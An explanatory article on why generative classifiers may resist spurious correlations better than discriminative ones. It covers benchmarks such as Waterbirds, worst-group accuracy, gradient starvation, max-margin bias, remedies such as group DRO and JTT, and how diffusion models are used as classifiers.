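# Why and when generative classifiers resist spurious correlations

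## Two ways to classify, and what a spurious correlation is

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from a training set of inputs already labeled with their correct classes. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs in each class look like. To label a new input, it estimates how probable that input is under each class, weights this by how common the class is, and picks the class with the highest result. For more than a decade, most neural-network classifiers have been discriminative.

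Classifiers often fail because they rely on a feature, such as the scenery behind an animal, that was correlated with the label in the training data but isn't elsewhere. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, claim that generative classifiers are less prone to this failure because they have to model the whole input, not just the few features that separate the classes most easily. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, dispute this for text, arguing that generative classifiers can depend on such features even more than discriminative ones do.

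### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative classifier outputs p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. The ordinary way to train one is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Logistic regression is the simplest example for two classes. It sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the features x₁ to xₚ:

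log [ p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x) ] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

Training chooses the weights β. Nothing in the formula describes which inputs are common and which are rare.

A generative classifier models p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label, which goes by the name of class-conditional likelihood. It also needs the class prior p(y), the frequency of each class before anyone has seen the input. Bayes' rule combines the two:

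p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) has the same value for every class, so it cannot affect which class comes out ahead. The classifier can leave it out and choose

predicted label = argmax over y of p(x|y) p(y)

where "argmax" means the class for which the product is largest.

Suppose, for example, that a quarter of the birds in a collection of photographs are waterbirds and the rest are landbirds, and that x records only whether the bird has a hooked bill. Suppose also that 40% of the waterbirds and 10% of the landbirds have one. For a bird with a hooked bill, the products are 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.100 for "waterbird" and 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075 for "landbird", so the classifier answers "waterbird". Dividing 0.100 by the sum of the two products, 0.175, gives a probability of about 0.57. With a prior of only one waterbird in ten birds, the products would be 0.04 and 0.09, and the answer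 would change to "landbird". A discriminative classifier trained on the original photographs would output something near 0.57 for a hooked bill without estimating how common hooked bills are among waterbirds.

Bayes' rule is an identity, so with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models both methods arrive at the same p(y|x). They differ when data are limited or when a model's assumptions are wrong. As *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) explains, naive Bayes, the usual generative counterpart of logistic regression, treats the features as independent, while logistic regression avoids that assumption but fixes the form of the log odds. Ng and Jordan proved in 2001 that logistic regression has the lower error with unlimited data, but that naive Bayes approaches its own limiting error with fewer examples. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*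 (2023) restates this result and objects that the original proof assumes logistic regression can minimize the error rate directly, which is impractical. The classic comparison also concerns new data of the same kind as the training data, whereas spurious correlations cause errors when the data change.

### Core and spurious features

The running example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which provides the species name and a pixel-level outline of the bird in each photograph. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection,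 using oceans or natural lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo or broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

The bird is the core feature, because its relation to the label is the same in training and testing. The background is the spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the test data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this distinction by splitting the input into a core part, whose distribution given the label, p(core|y), stays fixed between training and test, and a spurious part, for which p(spurious|y) changes. In Waterbirds, the probability of a water background given a waterbird is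 0.95 in the training set and 0.5 in the test set.

On this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to some change in the data. If the test photographs had kept the 95% split, the background would have been a legitimate and fairly good clue. Researchers use the term more loosely. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) collects definitions from published papers. Many of them depend on whether a correlation holds outside the training data, but the term is also used for correlations that have nothing to do with the object being classified, even if they would hold there.

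A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, for instance "water in the picture, therefore waterbird". The shortcut gives the right answer for the majority groups, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the wrong answer for the minority groups, in which it contradicts the label. *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each group in Waterbirds:

| Group | Type | Training images | Test images |
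|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Majority | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | Minority | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | Minority | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | Majority | 1,057 | 642 |

Waterbirds is artificial, so its makers could produce as many minority examples for the test set as they wanted. Other datasets have the same structure, though nobody built it in. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

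### Subpopulation shift and domain shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups, each making up its own share of the total.

In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. In Waterbirds, for example, the domains are the four groups, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 11% of the test images. In a domain shift, which Koh and colleagues call domain generalization, the test data come from domains that are absent from training. In their Camelyon17 dataset, the classifier must detect tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from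 a hospital that is not in the training set. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so a staining pattern that helped to predict tumours in the training hospitals may mislead the classifier in the new one.

Some datasets combine a domain shift with a subpopulation shift. FMoW is a set of satellite images labeled by land use. Its training images come from earlier years than its test images, which is a domain shift. The researchers also score each model on the region where it does worst, which adds a subpopulation shift.

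Under a subpopulation shift, the training set contains at least a few counterexamples to the shortcut that a model could learn from, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Under a domain shift, it may contain none, and people may not know beforehand which features will be spurious.

A subpopulation shift can occur without a spurious correlation. *Change is Hard* (2023) separates spurious correlations from three other problems: classes of unequal size, attributes of unequal frequency, and attributes missing from the training data. Real datasets combine these problems. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so errors on waterbirds over land can come partly from the rarity of waterbirds, not just the background.

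### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new data drawn like the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on data drawn differently. For subpopulation shifts researchers usually report worst-group accuracy instead, which is the lowest accuracy over all groups defined by label and spurious feature:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on group g)

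A high average accuracy can hide complete failure on some groups. In Waterbirds, the crudest shortcut is to answer "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. On data with the training proportions, this rule is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, an average accuracy of 95%. It is wrong for all 240 images where the bird and background don't match, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. On the balanced test set, it gets half the images right, which is worse than answering "landbird" every time (78%).

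Average accuracy can hide complete failure on a small group. A classifier that mislabelled every waterbird on land and nothing else would score 98.8% on data with the training proportions. Trained networks show less extreme gaps of this type. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training set, since a plain average over the balanced test set would have counted the rare groups far more heavily.

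Some papers, such as *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), report worst-group error instead of worst-group accuracy. Worst-group error is the highest error rate over the groups, which equals one minus worst-group accuracy. To compute either measure, researchers have to know the spurious feature and record it for each test image. For a domain shift such as Camelyon17, where the spurious features are not known in advance, they use plain OOD accuracy instead.

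### Effective robustness

OOD accuracy is an imperfect measure of robustness, because a model that is better in general tends to score higher on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy falls by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

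Their remedy is to ask how much OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. They gathered 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the standard one. After a rescaling of both axes, the 78 models with ordinary training fell close to a straight line. The line gives a baseline β, the OOD accuracy that one would predict from a given ID accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above or below it:

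ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose the line predicts 68% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, and 79% for a model with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the second has 76 − 79 = −3 points.

Few models lie clearly above the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and found nearly perfect linear trends for many pairs of datasets. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line. On ImageNet, Taori and colleagues found that the main exceptions among the most accurate models had trained on far more data, and these models gained only about one to two points on newly collected test sets.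 A training method that puts models well above the line without extra data would therefore do something that ordinary improvements do not.

A method with a positive ρ isn't necessarily useful, because it could raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberately altered images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness. They were above the line but less accurate on the shifted data than the ordinary models they were derived from.

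The measure also needs a clear trend to compare against, which some datasets lack. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy on the new hospital, so a model's position relative to a fitted line means much less there. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the trend can even reverse when many training labels are wrong and a spurious feature is present, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

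Models with different training data are also harder to compare, because data that is in-distribution for one is not in-distribution for the other. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse the conclusion about which model is more robust, and proposes a baseline that uses a test set for each training distribution. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training all their generative and discriminative models from scratch.

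## How discriminative training comes to rely on shortcuts

A spurious feature can help a classifier predict the label when the core feature leaves it uncertain, as when a photograph shows only a blurred bird. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on in-distribution data.

It is harder to explain why ERM produces shortcuts when the core feature alone determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds and the hair does in CelebA. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best possible classifier for the training distribution then depends only on the core feature, so it would also be the best one after the shift. However, many classifiers fit the training set perfectly, and the training procedure determines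 which one is learned.

### Majority examples stop contributing

Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the model outputs a score f(x) whose sign is its prediction. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is then

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to the margin is

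d(loss)/dm = −1/(1 + e^m)

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to an example's margin is equal in size to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 at margin 0 and about 0.018 at margin 4, so the example contributes roughly 1/28 as much at margin 4 as it did at margin 0.

Suppose a linear model has two features. The core feature always equals y. The spurious feature equals B·y for 95% of the examples and −B·y for the other 5%, where B sets its scale. When all weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output has size 0.5 on every example. The average gradient then has size 0.5 for the core weight and 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × B = 0.45B for the spurious weight. If B is larger than about 1.1, the spurious weight grows faster at first.

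Now suppose the spurious feature alone has brought the model to 95% confidence. The probability on the wrong label is 0.05 for majority examples and 0.95 for minority examples. The average push on the core weight is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of what it was at the start. Half of it comes from the minority examples, which are 5% of the data. If the model finds some other way to fit those examples until every margin reaches 4, the push falls to 0.018. Li and colleagues observed this decay in a discriminative text classifier, where the gradients of majority examples vanished early in training.

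### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which the most frequent features of a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, generalized the idea to features of different strength. They approximated a very wide network by a linear model and split the training data into features, each with a strength s and a response z*, which measures how much the fully trained network uses that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2:

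dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the same examples contain both. The proof covers only two features, two classes and the linear approximation, so they also ran experiments on ordinary networks.

In the simplest experiment, a small network learned to classify two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then separated them by horizontal position alone, with a boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

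One remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, (λ/2)·f(x)². The model can then no longer keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in the strongest feature. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since the result comes from a variant with four settings tuned separately for this task.

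On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color is spuriously correlated with their label, the spectral decoupling penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. To find out why, Pezeshki and colleagues tested the trained networks on blank images that had only the color. The ERM network and the network trained with the penalty both followed the color and scored 9.4%. The penalty had therefore left the shortcut in place but allowed the network to learn the shapes of the digits as well, and these outweighed the color when both were present.

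This dataset is not a clean test of starvation, though. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the training label only 75% of the time, while the color predicts it 80% to 90% of the time. Color is therefore the better predictor in training, even for a classifier that has learned both features perfectly. Every method was also tuned on the test environment, as is usual for this task, so the score shows how well the penalty can work when the shift is known in advance.

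### Why gradient descent tends to the max-margin solution

Gradient descent keeps changing a model's weights after the model classifies every training example correctly, because the loss is still above zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out how the weights change for linear models on linearly separable data, meaning data that a flat boundary can divide into the two classes without error. Once the model classifies every example correctly, multiplying all the weights by a constant larger than one lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction affects which class the model predicts.

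For large margins, an example's contribution to the gradient is close to e^(−m). Take two examples with margins 4 and 6. The first contributes about seven times as much as the second. When the weights have doubled, the margins are 8 and 12, and the first contributes about 55 times as much. In the end, only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of the weights, and each update moves the boundary away from them. The direction converges to that of the max-margin solution, the separating boundary that lies farthest from the nearest training points:

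minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

An example's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖, the norm (length) of the weight vector. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 therefore put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example.

Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from that direction shrinks only as 1/log t. The result is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimizers such as Adam have a different bias. They extend the theorem to deep networks only in a restricted setting, so the max-margin solution is an idealization for the networks people actually use.

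### Why that solution can include the shortcut

The max-margin solution sometimes ignores a spurious feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the two-feature model above, in which the core feature equals y exactly. If the two weights are w_core and w_spu, the majority examples require w_core + B·w_spu ≥ 1, and the minority examples require w_core − B·w_spu ≥ 1. Adding these gives w_core ≥ 1, so the smallest-norm solution is w_core = 1 and w_spu = 0. This holds however rare the minority examples are, as long as there is at least one.

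Real core features vary from example to example, which affects how large the weights must be to separate the classes. Using images of handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating the classes by their core features takes larger weights as the number of training examples grows. They suspect that larger samples contain more atypical examples. Because the minority group is small, its members can be separated with much smaller weights than the whole dataset requires. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew.

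A small case shows the consequence. Suppose that the hardest majority example has a core value of only 0.25 in the direction of its label, that the hardest minority example has a core value of 1, and that B = 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w_core = 4. One that uses both features has to satisfy

0.25·w_core + w_spu ≥ 1 (majority)
w_core − w_spu ≥ 1 (minority)

The smallest solution that fits every training example is w_core = 1.6 and w_spu = 0.6, with a norm of 1.7 instead of 4. But if a new example has a core value of 0.25 and the opposite background, its margin is 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so this classifier gets it wrong. The classifier that uses only the core feature would get it right.

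Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the norm needed to separate the minority group by the core features, divided by the norm needed to separate the whole training set. With B = 1, the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_spu ≤ 1/r − 1

The spurious weight is at least 0.6 when r = 0.04 and at most 0.11 when r = 0.9. A stronger spurious correlation shrinks the minority group, which lowers r.

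They describe a second failure, which comes from stopping gradient descent before it converges. The first updates move the spurious weight in proportion to how much larger the majority is than the minority. Later updates would undo this, but by then the gradients are so small that the correction takes extremely long. To isolate the effect, they built a balanced dataset and duplicated its majority examples until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the larger set were still more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature.

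### Memorizing the minority examples through noise

A model can also fit the minority examples when its inputs are high-dimensional. Every photograph has details unrelated to the label, such as the exact pattern of the leaves, and a model can use them to recognize individual training images. Puli and colleagues studied this with a linear model whose input has a core feature equal to y, a spurious feature with B = 10, and 298 features of random noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training data and in 10% of the test data.

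After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but scored under 40% on the test set. It was right on about 90% of the test examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and on about 30% of the others. Using the core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on both groups.

The max-margin solution explains this, because memorization adds very little to the weight norm. If the model adds a multiple of one example's noise vector to its weights, that example's margin changes by about 298 times the multiple. Other examples' margins typically change by only about √298 ≈ 17 times the multiple, in random directions. Suppose a spurious weight of 0.1 gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of −1. Raising one minority margin from −1 to 1 through noise adds only 4/298 ≈ 0.013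 to the squared norm. For ten minority examples, the squared norm is then about 0.01 + 0.13 = 0.14, ignoring their small effects on each other's margins. Using the core feature instead requires a weight of 1, which gives a squared norm of 1.

Memorizing more minority examples requires a larger weight norm, so the theorem that Puli and colleagues prove requires the minority to be less than a tenth of the training set and small relative to the number of features. It also requires a sufficiently large B. Under these conditions, the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature with high probability, and it misclassifies at least half of new minority examples. Memorization doesn't help on new examples because their noise is different.

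How well this describes real images depends on whether their spurious features are as prominent as a large B implies. Some recent evidence suggests they can be. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that when the spurious feature was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity, ERM-trained image classifiers relied on it almost exclusively, and their accuracy on the minority groups dropped steeply.

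Puli and colleagues also show that equal margins would prevent the problem in their linear model. If there are fewer features than training examples, a classifier that gives every example the same margin uses only the core feature. Their method, margin control, therefore uses losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold. Like spectral decoupling, it stops the model from becoming ever more confident about the majority examples, and it needs no group labels for training.

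### Do larger models make it worse?

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether a larger model's greater capacity to memorize harms performance on the worst group. They trained models of different sizes with group reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all groups count equally. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet, a standard image network. On Waterbirds they trained a logistic regression on random features computed from a pretrained network's output, and varied the number of features.

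| Dataset | Best small model: worst-group test error | Models large enough for zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | More than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. The large models fitted the minority examples in the training set perfectly but did badly on new ones, as would be expected if they had memorized the training examples. On synthetic data, the harm disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

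Sagawa and colleagues explain the reliance on shortcuts by comparing how many examples a classifier has to memorize under each strategy. If the bird's appearance left 10% of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds ambiguous, a classifier that used the bird would have to memorize about 480 images, while one that used the background and always recognized it would have to memorize only the 240 minority images. Each memorized example adds to the norm of the weights, so the max-margin solution favors the background. They proved that this leads to a worst-group error of at least two thirds in a linear model with enough noise features, whereas a model without noise features can stay below one quarter. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, with at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples in the majority. It also assumes a noisy core feature, so it does not apply when the core feature alone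 suffices.

Reweighting fails in large models for a related reason. The max-margin solution depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights in the loss. Removing majority examples does change it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten points lower than that of the best small model trained with reweighting on all the data.

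These experiments suggest that extra capacity can cancel the benefit of reweighting, because a large model can memorize the examples that reweighting was meant to emphasize. They do not show that larger models are worse under plain ERM. Without reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ERM with several types of image and text networks and found that greater size did not hurt the worst group and sometimes helped it. Larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds, but Li and colleagues, who trained from scratch, saw no improvement on it when they went from a 50-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* also treats the 2020 finding as a result about reweighting and analyzes ERM separately.

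### Remedies that keep the discriminative model

Most remedies try to make the minority examples count for more. They differ in how they find those examples and in whether someone has to label the groups first.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimize over models f: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

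*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes group DRO as raising the weight of groups with a high loss during training. The method needs a group label for every training example and a model that cannot simply memorize the minority, because once a network has driven every group's loss close to zero, there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO helps strongly regularized networks but not standard ones that reach zero training error.

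Learning from Failure (LfF) does not need group labels. It trains two networks at the same time and pushes the first to rely on the shortcut. Examples that the first network gets wrong probably contradict the shortcut, so LfF gives them more weight when training the second.

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary ERM model for several epochs (passes through the training set) and picks out the training examples with a high loss. It then trains a second model on a dataset in which these examples appear more often. JTT needs no group labels for training, but it assumes that high-loss examples come from minority groups. This assumption can fail, because a blurred or mislabeled photo of a bird on its usual background can also have a high loss.

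Methods of this kind can still depend on group labels indirectly if researchers use a validation set with group labels to choose settings such as the length of the first stage. When Puli and colleagues compared methods without group labels in the training or validation data, margin control always did better than ERM and the two-stage methods. Li and colleagues likewise chose the settings for all their models by in-distribution accuracy, which doesn't require group labels.

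Class reweighting (RWY) gives every class the same total weight and needs only class labels. It can help when the imbalance between classes is related to the spurious correlation, as with the rare blond men in CelebA, but it does not weaken the correlation within a class. In Waterbirds, equal class weights would raise the share of total weight on waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5%, but 95% of the weight in each class would still belong to birds on the matching background.

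Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits the final layer of a trained network on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Building this dataset requires group labels. Without them, DFR can only balance the classes, which Li and colleagues treat as equivalent to RWY. DFR also fails if gradient starvation kept the earlier layers from learning the core feature, because a new final layer cannot recover it.

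## How a diffusion or language model becomes a classifier

Group DRO, JTT and the other remedies keep a discriminative model and change its data or its loss. A generative classifier replaces that model with one that gives the class-conditional likelihood p(x|y) for every class. Li and colleagues use diffusion models for images and autoregressive language models for text. A language model computes log p(x|y) exactly, in one pass through the network per class, whereas a diffusion model only approximates it and needs many passes for a usable estimate.

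### Adding noise and predicting it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Each training step starts with a clean image x and a noise image ε, whose values are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t, a whole number from 1 to 1,000, sets the noise level. As t goes from 1 to 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from close to 1, where the image is almost clean, to close to 0, where almost nothing of the image remains. A neural network takes the noisy image x_t, the timestep and the class label y, and estimates the noise as ε_θ(x_t, t, y). Training minimizes the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖², averaged over images, timesteps and noise samples. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps.

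For a given noisy image, predicting the noise amounts to estimating the clean image, because either one determines the other. A label that provides information about the clean image can therefore improve the noise prediction. For example, at a noise level where ᾱ_t = 0.64, a pixel with a clean value of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 has a noisy value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the clean value as 0.5, the implied noise is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1, and the error is zero. If a wrong label shifts that estimate to 0.2, the implied noise is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.2)/0.6 = 1.4, and the squared error is 0.16. In a well-trained model, the label that fits the image gives the lower error on average.

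Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an encoder turns a 256 × 256 color image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, and the diffusion model adds and predicts noise on this grid. They trained one model on each dataset, with the default settings for image generation. Training each model took about three days on a single graphics processor.

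### From denoising error to likelihood

The exact likelihood p(x|y) of a diffusion model is an integral over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to x, and nobody can compute it in practice. Diffusion models therefore rely on a variational lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds log p(x|y):

log p(x|y) ≥ −E[ Σ_t w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² ] + (a term for the last denoising step) + C

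E stands for the average over noises, w_t is a weight for each noise level, and C is the same for every class. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, drop the term for the last step, which is typically small, and set every weight to 1. They then use the following approximation, where E now averages over timesteps as well:

log p(x|y) ≈ −E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² ] + C

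Li and colleagues omit the minus sign from this approximation. As written, their formula would give the highest likelihood to the class with the largest error, but their procedure correctly picks the class with the smallest error.

Once the weights are changed, the result is no longer a true lower bound on the log-likelihood. But even the exact bound could rank the classes wrongly, because its distance from log p(x|y) may differ from class to class. The argument for equal weights is mainly empirical. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested both versions on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At a resolution of 256 × 256, equal weights gave 77.5% accuracy and the exact bound gave 71.6%. At 512 × 512, the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%. The noise-predicting part of this model was trained with equal weights, and they found that departing from the training weights lowers accuracy.

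### The Diffusion Classifier algorithm

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues call their method Diffusion Classifier. It works with any diffusion model that takes a class or a text prompt as input, and it needs no further training. To classify an image x:

1. Draw N pairs of a timestep t and a noise ε.
2. For each pair, mix the noise into the image to get x_t.
3. Run the network on each x_t once for every class, with that class as the label, and record the squared error of the predicted noise.
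4. Average the N errors for each class.
5. Choose the class with the lowest average.

All the classes share the same N pairs because the error depends far more on the particular noise than on the label. Suppose three noises give errors of 0.300, 0.250 and 0.400 under "waterbird" and 0.306, 0.255 and 0.407 under "landbird". "Waterbird" has the lower error on every noise, by 0.005 to 0.007, so the comparison is clear after three draws. If "waterbird" had instead received only the first and third noises and "landbird" only the second, their average errors would be 0.350 and 0.255, and the classifier would choose "landbird".

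In general, if the errors under two classes each have variance s² and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is

2s²(1 − r)

With separate noises for each class, r is 0 and the variance is 2s². With shared noises and r = 0.99, the variance is 0.02s², so a hundredth as many draws give the same precision. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues compare this to paired difference tests in statistics. In their example, they tested a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog with the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", another large white breed. The error under either prompt varied widely from one noise to the next, but the difference between the prompts was much more consistent. They report that without shared noises, even thousands of samples are too few to tell classes apart reliably.

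The choice of timesteps also affects accuracy. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the best single timestep was near t = 500. This is probably because with very little noise the network can recover the image whatever the label, and with very heavy noise too little of the image is left to compare with the label. But spreading the draws evenly over the full range worked better than concentrating them all near the middle, and recent work mostly still spreads them evenly. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) samples uniformly over 50 timesteps, but for tasks about attributes it samples only from timesteps 800 to 999, where the noise is heaviest.

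Several attempts to improve the estimate failed. On a tenth of the Pets test images, replacing the usual Gaussian noise with zero noise and varying only the timestep lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 41.3%, probably because the network had not been trained on such inputs. Measuring the error only near the center of the image, where the animal is more likely to be, also lowered accuracy.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the method as free of settings to tune, but with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, they chose between absolute and squared errors for each dataset. Absolute errors gave better results on roughly half of the datasets, and they have no explanation for this. For the model trained on ImageNet, squared errors were better throughout.

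### What one classification costs

The basic algorithm needs C × N passes through the network to classify an image, where C is the number of classes and N is the number of noises. On Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon17, Li and colleagues use 100 noises for each of two classes, or 200 passes per image. A discriminative ResNet-50 needs one pass and has 26 million parameters, compared with the diffusion model's 395 million. Li and colleagues say that diffusion-based classifiers currently need too much computation at inference to be practical.

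The number of passes can be cut when there are many classes, because a few noises are enough to rule most of them out. Diffusion Classifier therefore has a staged version, which tries every class on a small number of noises, discards those with the highest average errors, and spends the remaining passes on the rest. FMoW has 62 land-use classes. Li and colleagues use 100 noises for each class and then 400 more for each of the best five:

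62 × 100 + 5 × 400 = 8,200 passes

Testing all 62 classes with the full 500 noises would take 31,000 model evaluations. Discarding classes in stages saves nothing on Waterbirds or CelebA, because they have only two classes and eliminating one already decides the answer.

Even the staged version is slow on a dataset with many more classes. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify one Pets image with Stable Diffusion on a consumer graphics card. An ImageNet image, with 1,000 possible classes, took 100,000 passes and about 1,000 seconds. Lower resolution would reduce the time. More hardware would too, since the passes are independent and can run in parallel.

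They also tried using CLIP, a faster discriminative model that matches images to captions, as a first filter. CLIP picked the 20 most plausible classes, and the diffusion model chose among them. This cut the time for an ImageNet image from 1,000 to 150 seconds and raised accuracy from 61.4% to 62.6%. Such a filter could make the classifier less resistant to shortcuts, because the diffusion model cannot choose the correct class if a misleading background has led the discriminative model to exclude it.

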